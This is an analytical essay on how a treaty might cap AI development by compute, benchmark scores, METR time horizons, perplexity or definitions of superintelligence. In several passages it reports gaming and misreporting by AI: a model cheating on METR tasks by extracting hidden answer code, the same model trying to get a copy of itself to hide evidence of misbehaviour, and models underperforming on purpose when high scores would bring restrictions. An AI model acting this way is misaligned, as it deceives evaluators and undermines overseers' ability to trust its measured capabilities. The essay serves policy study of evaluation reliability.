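The AI researcher Sara Hooker doubts that any fixed number can work. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, she thinks the link from compute to risk is very uncertain and keeps shifting quickly, and she calls thresholds with a fixed number "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". One of her reasons is that a model can become riskier without more training, for instance when users let it reason for longer. A schedule for adjusting the limit can correct for steady yearly efficiency gains, but not for large differences in risk between models trained with the same compute.

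*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) accepts that compute can be a poor proxy but defends its use until governments have agencies that can evaluate AI systems well, because compute and cost may be the only workable measures before then. This argument is persuasive for the paper's main example, a duty to register large models. For rules that stop developers from deploying a model, the paper calls for careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that can change over time, and a ban on training seems to need at least as much care.

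The objection applies less strongly to the filter that Heim and Koessler propose, since regulators could add other measures if compute became less closely linked to capability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also supports using compute as a filter, but says compute thresholds should not determine when a risky activity may go ahead. A moratorium based on compute alone uses them to determine which training runs may go ahead.

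MIRI cites Hooker's work among the sources on the limitations of compute thresholds, but argues that compute tracks capability better when a treaty also restricts research into new methods. The restrictions are meant to stabilize the relationship between compute and capability, which Hooker says keeps changing. If they can be enforced, this answers the part of her objection that concerns training methods. It does not answer the part about longer reasoning, because governments would still allow people to run existing models. Negotiators who found the research restrictions unacceptable could not use this argument, and would have to keep lowering the limit without knowing how fast it needed to fall.

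## Setting a limit in benchmark scores or task length

A limit on capability would avoid much of this trouble. If a treaty banned models that score higher than GPT-5 on an agreed set of tests, better training methods would not loosen the limit, and nobody would have to decide how much of a teacher model's compute to count toward its student's total. The same rule would cover a small distilled model and a very large one if they could do the same things. But developers can't measure a score until they have a model to test, whereas they can calculate a training run's compute before it starts.

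### Testing a model before it is finished

A training ban based on scores needs either a forecast or tests during the training run. A forecast might extend the trend in earlier models' scores or use the model's prediction error early in the run. Either kind of forecast can miss an ability that appears suddenly.

Tests during the run would use checkpoints, the copies of a partly trained model that developers save as they go. The developer could give inspectors a checkpoint each time the run's compute doubled, and continue only if the score was far enough below the limit. Doublings are a sensible interval because Ho and colleagues assume that capability rises with the logarithm of compute, so each doubling would add about the same number of points. The margin below the limit would have to cover the gain from one doubling. A run of 10^26 FLOP first tested at 10^24 would need seven tests during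 training and another at the end.

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, starts each test by trying out tools and settings on a small set of tasks to get the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. It then launches about 1,000 runs on a larger set and checks them for cheating. The runs should take about a day, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the whole process at one to two weeks or more. At that pace, eight tests would take two to four months. Thousands of chips would stand idle if the developer paused training to wait for each result, but if training continued, the model could pass the limit while the inspectors were still testing an older copy.

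A pretraining checkpoint can continue a passage of text but is poor at following instructions or using tools. To find out what it could do after post-training, inspectors would have to post-train a copy themselves, about as well as the developer would. Testing is easier during post-training, when the model can already attempt tasks. Inspectors would have to keep testing through that stage, because a model could stay under the limit in every pretraining test and cross it during reinforcement learning.

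Inspectors may also test a different model from the one the developer finishes. Anthropic gave METR an early version of the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, notes that this version was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Testing the stronger version erred on the side of safety, but a developer under a ban would rather submit the weaker one.

And even a perfect checkpoint test finds a breach only after it has happened, when somebody may already have stolen a copy.

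### A limit in ECI points

The Epoch Capabilities Index treats benchmarks like exams of varying difficulty, taken by overlapping groups of students. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that links a model to a benchmark:

Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The capability is the model's ECI. A model whose ECI equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the benchmark's slope determines how sharply scores rise around that point. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. As ECI rises from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together from all the scores it has collected. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

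A treaty could forbid training any model beyond an ECI of 150, meaning no better than GPT-5 overall. However, the scale is not fixed. Epoch AI warns that values may shift slightly as it adds data, even for models whose own results have not changed, and that it may revisit the two reference models. A model at 149.8 could become illegal after Epoch adds another model's test results. To prevent this, the treaty would have to freeze the list of benchmarks and their estimated difficulties as of a set date.

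Freezing the set of benchmarks creates another problem. Epoch gives a model a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) only if at least four of its benchmark scores are between 10% and 90%, since scores near either end are a poor guide to capability. A model that scored above 90% on nearly every frozen benchmark would therefore have no ECI score, even though the treaty was meant to stop such models. The drafters would need to add a clause that treats them as over the limit.

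A limit on a single score could also miss a highly specialised model, which Epoch acknowledges may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field. Epoch calculates separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A treaty could cap these too, but that would mean more tests and more disputes.

### A limit in hours of human work

METR's time horizon has a unit that is easier to picture. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. For some tasks it has to rely on an expert's estimate. Each AI model attempts the same tasks several times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate. In an analysis published in March, METR (2026) sets out the curve, which can be written as:

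Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of only about 1.2 hours, so whether it exceeds a limit of "eight hours" depends on which success rate the drafters choose.

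An eight-hour limit at 50% reliability would forbid training a model that succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person a full working day. The horizon measures the difficulty of the task, though people often take it for the length of time a model can work alone. Models that succeed are usually several times faster than people. A model with a low horizon can also succeed on some long tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

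METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, which makes them tidier than most paid work. The people METR times are also new to the material, so an employee who knew the project would often be faster. An eight-hour limit could therefore still let a developer train a model that does half a day of an experienced employee's work. It could also allow a model that has a short time horizon on software tasks but a dangerous skill in another field.

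Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's current set take people eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured human times for just five of them when it announced the set in January. METR considers any result above 16 hours unreliable. Below that, the error is often still a factor of two in each direction, so a model measured at eight hours could be anywhere from four to 16. The ECI is no more precise. When Epoch launched it, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so the twelve-point range for GPT-4 equals about a fivefold difference in task length.

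### How the scoring changes the result

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different time horizons from the same runs. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard harness, the software that gives a model its tasks and tools. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

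| How METR treated cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. A 24-hour limit would have allowed Sol under the standard method and banned it under the other two. Under the standard method, each cheating attempt lowers the score, so a model that cheats a lot would be more likely to be legal than an equally able model that doesn't. Leaving the attempts out is no better, since it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. A regulator could repair the tasks and run them again, but that takes longer, and the model may find another bug.

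A model's measured 50% horizon also depends on statistical choices. In early March METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and left Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In an analysis published later that month, METR altered the data so that the model never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, and changed nothing else. Although this made the model's record strictly better, its horizon fell to nine hours, because failures on easy tasks had been flattening the fitted curve. A developer could thus bring a model closer to meeting a legal limit by fixing its careless mistakes. Leaving out the tasks whose text is public had an even larger effect, cutting the horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, so under an eight-hour limit that choice alone would have decided whether Anthropic could train the model.

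Harnesses have caused the widest gaps in benchmark scores. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. The foundation behind it, ARC Prize, is unrelated to the ARC that tested GPT-4. In its standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. A second harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for both at different settings of reasoning effort, which include these:

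| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize publishes both scores because they measure different things. The standard harness compares models under equal conditions, and the adapter measures how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. The two scores are easy to confuse. TNW, a technology news site, conceded in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness.

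A ban depends on what a model can do, so inspectors should test each model with the harness (the software that runs it) that brings out its best performance. They can't know which harness that is. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with no change to its parameters, when the harness let it keep its reasoning and condensed the history. If a treaty names one harness, it permits models that do much better with another. If it counts the best score anyone ever gets, a developer can break the law because someone else wrote a better harness.

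### Faulty and exhausted tests

Some of the most respected benchmarks contain many errors. FrontierMath consists of hundreds of original mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted, and many take a researcher hours or days. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

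Coding tests have had similar problems. In February 2026 OpenAI told developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, which tests models on adding features to real software projects. It retracted the advice in July after an audit of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated check with a final human judgement found 200 broken tasks and a separate review by software engineers found 249, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. Some tests reject working code because it lacks details that weren't in the instructions, and others accept unfinished work. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

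Suppose a treaty set the limit at 75% on SWE-bench Pro. One percentage point is about seven tasks, and OpenAI disputes at least 200 tasks. A developer whose model scored 77% could argue that faulty tests had accepted bad code, and might be right. Another model could be more capable but score only 73% because the tests rejected correct answers. Researchers can tolerate such errors when comparing models, but they are much harder to accept in a rule that cancels a project.

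Benchmarks also saturate. Epoch AI finds that the best models tend to get nearly everything right within one to three years. Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, saturated faster. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026 and that Claude Fable 5 reached 88% on the corrected version. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% for that model. If drafters had set the limit at 50% in January, well above the best scores at the time, developers would have passed it by June, probably before the treaty took effect.

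A saturated test still works for enforcing a low limit, since a model that scores 98% has clearly exceeded 50%. But it is useless for holding developers at the current frontier. Tier 4 has 43 problems, so Astra's score leaves room for about one more correct answer, and a model slightly better than Astra would get the same 100% as one vastly better.

A harder test is the obvious remedy, but someone must then work out which score on it matches the old limit. Epoch's method can do this if enough models have taken both tests and their scores are spread out. During a moratorium, the only models available would be those at or below the current frontier. Most of them might score close to zero on a test hard enough for more capable models, and nobody could then estimate the test's difficulty with much confidence.

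### When a low score lets the project continue

AI companies now publish high scores to attract customers. Under a ban, a developer would want a score just below the limit, and it would have many ways to get one. It could recommend an unsuitable harness or a low reasoning setting, like the one at which Astra scored 17.5%. It could delay the most useful post-training until the inspectors had left. It could also train the model to fail tasks that resemble the official test, which would be the hardest of these methods to detect.

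Honest testers can get low scores by accident. The OpenAI engineers who tripled Sol's result say they have more than once traced a surprisingly low score to a generic harness that discarded the model's reasoning. OpenAI had a reason to investigate because it wanted a higher score, but a developer under a ban would have an incentive to leave such a mistake uncorrected.

A model may also underperform without its developer's help. In experiments, researchers have got language models to do badly on chosen subjects while keeping their scores on others. Some models have also underperformed without being told to, when the material they were given implied that a high score would lead to restrictions. These experiments were mostly artificial and don't show how often this happens in ordinary tests.

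A model has to recognise a test to underperform only when it is being tested. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment. OpenAI also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR does not report that Sol scored low on purpose. It found the incidents somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed them and would probably notice worse ones. METR would worry more about a later model with far fewer visible faults, since that model might have learned to evade detection.

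### Secret tests, outside testers and margins

Keeping a test secret stops developers from training on the answers. That matters less under a moratorium, because training on the answers raises scores, and developers would want low scores to stay under the limit. Secrecy also makes it harder to train a model to fail particular tasks, but it is hard to maintain. OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* discloses that OpenAI owns 300 of the questions and can see all but 50 of them, with their solutions. A government could pay for its own test and show it to no company. But outsiders can't find errors in questions they have never seen, and a developer whose project the government had stopped would demand to see them.

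With outside testers, the developer no longer controls the harness and effort. Some models are already tested this way. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that the AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR all tested Claude Fable 5.2 before its release. Such testers still depend on the companies for access. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A treaty could give inspectors a legal right to examine the model and its reasoning, and enough time to fine-tune a copy on similar tasks, which can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss.

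A limit based on several tests is harder to evade than a limit based on one. A treaty could ban any model that exceeds the limit on any of five tests, so a developer would have to suppress the model's performance on all five to evade the ban. This rule would also produce more false positives. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly putting a harmless model over the limit, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. Banning only models that exceed the limit on at least two tests would cut that to about 2%, but it would permit a dangerous specialized model that exceeded the limit on only one.

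A wide margin is probably the best response to uncertainty. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends thresholds that leave enough room for errors in estimating risk, and Al Ramiah and colleagues want a substantial margin until evaluation methods improve. One way to build in a margin is to compare the limit with the top of the error range. Sol's standard result was 11.3 hours, with a range up to 40 hours, so a 24-hour limit would forbid it under that rule. Imprecise results would then count against the developer, giving it a reason to help inspectors get precise ones.

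Leaving a margin for error lowers the highest limit METR could check with any confidence. If its results are reliable only up to 16 hours and may be wrong by a factor of two, that limit is about eight hours, which Claude Opus 4.6 had already exceeded by METR's main estimate. Drafters would end up with a limit that existing models already exceeded, as MIRI did with compute, and would have to exempt those models or withdraw them.

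Scores may work better for adjusting a compute limit than as the limit itself. Al Ramiah and colleagues would tighten the compute limit when a model reached a given score with less compute than the previous best. Inspectors would then test finished models and could repeat a doubtful test before changing anyone's limit.

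## Setting a limit in perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. Developers can forecast it before a training run, as they can with compute, but like test scores it also reflects better methods and data.

### OpenAI's proposal

On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI considers perplexity, "used alongside other evaluations", the most promising basis for these thresholds. The criterion for passing the first would be monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing and why. OpenAI chose this criterion because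 models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

If developers agreed to this, they would in effect adopt a moratorium with a condition for ending it. But Altman and Brockman gave no number or timetable. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they also did not say who would check compliance or what would happen after a breach. In a post that NDTV Profit reproduces, Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" and added that "the details will matter a lot".

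The measure came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had argued for it on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wanted developers to commit to a first limit and stay within it until they reached a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* relays a Reuters report that he did not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. In Kaplow's terms, the limit would be a rule, but the condition for passing it is still a standard.

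### From prediction to perplexity

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss:

Perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 on three successive predictions. Its losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, which average 1.39, so its perplexity is 4. A model guessing among four equally likely tokens would have the same perplexity. An average loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of 7.4, and a loss of 1.9 gives 6.7. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a ban would apply to models below the limit.

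OpenAI published the average losses of its base models, which have only been pretrained, under the name "log-perplexity". Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test text as a fixed snapshot of company code, held out from training. The perplexities in the table assume that OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
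|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model he does not name | 0.76 | 2.1 | "Groundbreaking" results in mathematics |
| Models he expects | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further "transformative" abilities, as yet unknown |

### Forecasting the loss of a planned run

Loss falls smoothly as training runs grow, so developers can forecast it from small runs. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues showed this in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). In their experiments, loss fell by about 11% for every tenfold increase in compute. Two years later, the DeepMind researchers who trained Chinchilla fitted a formula that a developer can apply to a planned model:

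Loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ parameters^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ tokens^0.28

The first number is the estimated floor, the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and its training data became. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.86.

OpenAI tested this kind of forecast at a much larger scale with GPT-4. According to its 2023 technical report, it accurately predicted the model's final loss on internal code by extrapolating from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It made the prediction shortly after the run began but used none of the run's results, so it could have made it before starting. Skills were harder to predict. On one task in the report, larger models had been doing worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

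Even a good forecast may not be precise enough for a ban. In 2024 researchers from Epoch AI refitted the DeepMind formula to data they had reconstructed from the original paper, and put the floor at 1.82. Their version gives a loss of 1.93 for the same 70-billion-parameter model. The gap of 0.07 between the two versions is large, because loss falls slowly near the end of a big run. Under DeepMind's version, a limit of 1.85 would let the developer train this model on about 21 trillion tokens, and a limit of 1.84 on about 34 trillion. A developer can reduce the error by doing its own small runs with the methods it plans to use. Extending an old trend is riskier. OpenAI, for example, reports that its losses fell much faster in 2026, mostly because of long-term research and investment in compute.

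If the forecast is wrong, the developer can find out during the run. Inspectors would only have to measure how well a checkpoint predicts a fixed text, without post-training it, giving it tools or searching for the best harness. They could measure the loss many times and stop the run close to the limit.

A limit on loss would also tighten automatically as pretraining became more efficient, because a developer with a better method would reach the limit with less compute. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but prefers it to compute for this reason.

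### Comparing models from different developers

Developers split text into tokens in different ways. A model that uses longer tokens has more to predict each time, so its loss per token is higher. Measuring the loss per byte of text removes this difference:

Bits per byte = average loss per token ÷ (0.693 × average bytes per token)

The 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, converts the loss into bits. Two models that both score 0.72 bits per byte predict the text equally well. If the first model's tokens average 4 bytes and the second's average 4.4, their losses are 2.0 and 2.2, and their perplexities are 7.4 and 9.0. A ban on perplexities below 8 would stop the first model and permit the second. A developer could therefore get around the ban by switching to longer tokens.

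Microsoft avoided the problem by using OpenAI's tokens and, with permission, its test text. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for a model called MAI-2 Base, close to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. He described the shared test text as a special case and suggested that other laboratories might have to report bits per byte. Even OpenAI's figures may not be fully comparable with each other, since the company changed how it splits text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o. thezvi mentions a concern that the published graph doesn't correct for this change. If the new tokens are longer, the graph understates how much the later models improved.

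The choice of test text also matters, because a model trained mostly on code will predict code well even if it is weaker elsewhere. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, raised this objection to OpenAI's graph because developers have emphasized code more in recent models. OpenAI partly concedes the point, saying that a test on code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3. If a model's training data included the test text, its loss would also be misleadingly low, and a ban could then make a harmless model illegal.

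Some evidence suggests that the choice of text matters less than Ord feared. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of the base models behind 19 openly released reasoning models. He used web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all newer than the models' training data, and adjusted for differences in tokens. The three sets of results correlated strongly. But none of these developers had a reason to do badly on any particular kind of text. Under a ban, a developer that knew the test used code could leave some code out of pretraining and teach the model to program afterwards.

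### Progress that perplexity misses

Pachocki and Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, both acknowledge that a base model's loss misses gains made after pretraining, such as step-by-step reasoning. Kaplan replied to OpenAI on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool", useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. He notes that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning and thinks a complete scheme would have to compensate for the drawbacks of a limit on loss.

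OpenAI's figures suggest this gap is large. thezvi finds little difference on the graph between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and probably allowed GPT-5, which scores about 24 points higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

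To estimate how fast models would keep improving under a cap, Ivanov fitted a line that predicts a model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's loss. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models. If this pattern held under a cap, progress would continue at about 52% of its normal speed, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%.

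Ivanov calls this the most that a cap could slow progress, and is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. The estimate probably overstates the cap's effect. His data cover only 18 months, when developers were free to improve both pretraining and post-training. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would move staff and computing power to post-training. OpenAI's gain of 24 points between March 2023 and August 2025, about 10 points a year, also suggests a faster rate. Some of that gain came from the introduction of reasoning models, which Ivanov's data don't capture because they include only models that already reason.

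Slowing progress to half speed might still be useful to a government that wants time to improve safety methods. It would not be enough for one that wants to keep models below a fixed level of danger, because the permitted models would still reach that level, just later.

### Where to put the line

Nobody knows which loss corresponds to a dangerous skill. Pachocki admits that it was "not at all clear a priori" which abilities would appear at which loss, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted it. Pachocki also doesn't know what to expect between 0.68 and 0.70. A cautious drafter might choose 0.72 on OpenAI's test to stay clear of that range, but would be extrapolating from one company's models. thezvi adds that many things about the models were improving at once, so the lower loss may not have caused the breakthrough in mathematics. PYMNTS's *OpenAI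 Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* cites researchers at Google DeepMind for the point that a low loss doesn't guarantee correct answers.

Some of any text is unpredictable, so loss has a floor that no model can go below. The floor is unknown, which makes it hard to judge how far apart successive limits should be. Pachocki expects smaller falls in loss to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach it. Suppose the limit moves from 0.76 to 0.70. If the floor is 0.50, this lets developers remove 23% of the loss above the floor. If the floor is 0.65, the same step lets them remove 55% and could allow a much more capable model.

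### Details a perplexity rule would need

A treaty would have to specify the numerical limit, the test text, the unit (which should be bits per byte), and how much preceding text the model sees before each prediction, since more context usually lowers the loss. Several kinds of recent, secret text would be harder to game than one, and inspectors would need enough text to measure small differences. According to thezvi, OpenAI admits that its own sample is small. Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is partly an artefact of the measurement, though thezvi doubts it.

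The treaty would also have to specify when inspectors measure the loss. They should measure it throughout training and apply the limit to the lowest value they find. A single measurement at the end of pretraining could miss later improvement, because new methods can blur the boundary between stages, as OpenAI acknowledges. For example, a developer might stop ordinary pretraining just above the limit, begin reinforcement learning, and mix in more of the original training data.

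Developers could also raise the loss artificially. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives every token containing that letter a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text with a Z, however capable it is otherwise. More subtly, a developer could average the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution over all tokens. This would roughly halve the probability of each likely token and add up to 0.69 to the loss, without changing which token the model ranks first. A model with a loss of 0.76 could then score worse than GPT-3.5. Inspectors with the parameters and code could undo a trick this simple, but not if they had only the reported score.

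The treaty would need a second limit to cover post-training. Altman and Brockman's "other evaluations" could serve as one, but they would bring back the problems with benchmarks. MIRI's separate compute limit for post-training would be easier to apply in advance. A developer would then have to use small runs to forecast the full run's loss, show that the forecast was above the first limit by more than the likely error, and keep its reinforcement learning within the separate compute limit.

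InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that outsiders cannot yet check any of OpenAI's figures because they come from private code. Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless welcomed their publication and called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around", and thezvi wants every leading laboratory to publish its scores. He accepts that laboratories can't yet compare their scores, because the trend within each company matters most at first. That trend is enough to track how fast a company is improving, but a common limit would require an independent body to run the same test on every developer's models.

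## Prohibiting dangerous capabilities or superintelligence

Compute, test scores and perplexity are all proxies for danger. A law could instead directly prohibit superintelligence, or any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. Better training methods would not weaken such a ban, and in principle it would allow every harmless model. But someone has to decide whether a model meets the definition, and a model can't be tested before it is trained.

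### Competing definitions of superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories want a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in" (quoted in a draft bill on data centres, Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026).

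A developer planning a run of 10^26 FLOP can't apply this threshold, because nobody knows whether the resulting model would outperform all humans at nearly everything. Stuart Russell, who signed the Statement, called it a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a moratorium in the usual sense. That seems right, because the signatories specified who must be convinced before development goes ahead but left others to define the threshold.

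The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938, as reproduced by AGORA, 2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, defines superintelligence as AI that has, or could easily gain, "all of the characteristics" on a list. The list includes working autonomously for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives, and matching or exceeding human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks. A model that matched human performance but could not work autonomously for long would therefore not qualify.

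The senators' bill would require the Energy Department to plan for the possibility that superintelligence "seems likely to arise", according to the text at Congress.wiki, but would not forbid it. A vague definition of superintelligence does little harm in this kind of planning. Developers' duties depend on a compute figure, which the Energy Secretary could replace with a different definition if Congress approved, according to Congress Docket.

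It matters much more in a permanent ban, which Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative, proposed in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary from early that month, gives two definitions, and a system that meets either one would be banned. The first covers a system whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as a weaker system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" such abilities. The second covers systems able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity".

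The wording had become narrower by 23 September, when Sanders and Casar introduced the bill. Their press release, reposted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as an AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains", or could destroy or disempower humanity. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill's definition similarly, as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment.

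Whether GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, is covered depends on which definition is used. The last column is a judgement, since nobody has tested Astra against any of the definitions.

| Definition | Compared with people | Range | Does Astra fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Significantly outperforms all of them | Essentially all cognitive tasks | No |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Substantially smarter | All cognitive tasks | No |
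| S. 2938 | Matches or exceeds, and works autonomously for long stretches | Most domains or tasks | Doubtful |
| Sanders and Casar, early September | Matches or exceeds | A broad range of domains or tasks | Arguably yes |
| Sanders and Casar, 23 September | Exceeds | Most domains | Depends on which people and which domains |

The word "superintelligence" is not useful without a definition. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that on 22 September President Trump told the United Nations that American government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Under that usage, the term would cover ordinary AI systems such as spam filters.

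### "Match or exceed human cognitive performance"

This phrase doesn't specify which human the model is compared with. A model may draft contracts better than most adults but worse than most lawyers, and perhaps no model yet matches the best lawyer in the country. Using the average adult would set a very low bar, because that person can't do most skilled work at all.

Astra shows how much the choice matters. It solved almost all of the hardest FrontierMath problems, which hardly anyone can solve. But whether it matches people on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, all of which people can solve, depends on the harness.

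The word "match" also lowers the threshold to what many people call artificial general intelligence (AGI). Another Senate bill, reproduced by Bill Sponsor, defines AGI as systems with the potential to "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, the day Sanders announced his bill. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the same day that the model could qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If Brockman was right, the early wording might well have outlawed a model that customers were starting to use and required the new agency to supervise its destruction, as Sanders and Casar want for any superintelligence.

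Dropping "match" fixes part of this. A model exactly as good as people would be legal, and so would most versions of AGI. But tests are rarely precise enough to distinguish a model that equals people from one that is slightly better, and the later wording still doesn't specify which people the model is compared with.

### "A broad range of domains"

A "broad range" of fields could mean three or thirty. "Most" looks more exact because it means more than half, but using it first requires a list of the fields to be counted.

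Suppose a regulator lists 20 domains and a model beats people in nine of them, including mathematics. Nine is not a majority, so the model is legal. If the regulator then splits mathematics into algebra, geometry, statistics and number theory, and the model beats people in all four, it beats them in 12 of 23 domains, or 52%, and now counts as a superintelligence even though its capabilities have not changed.

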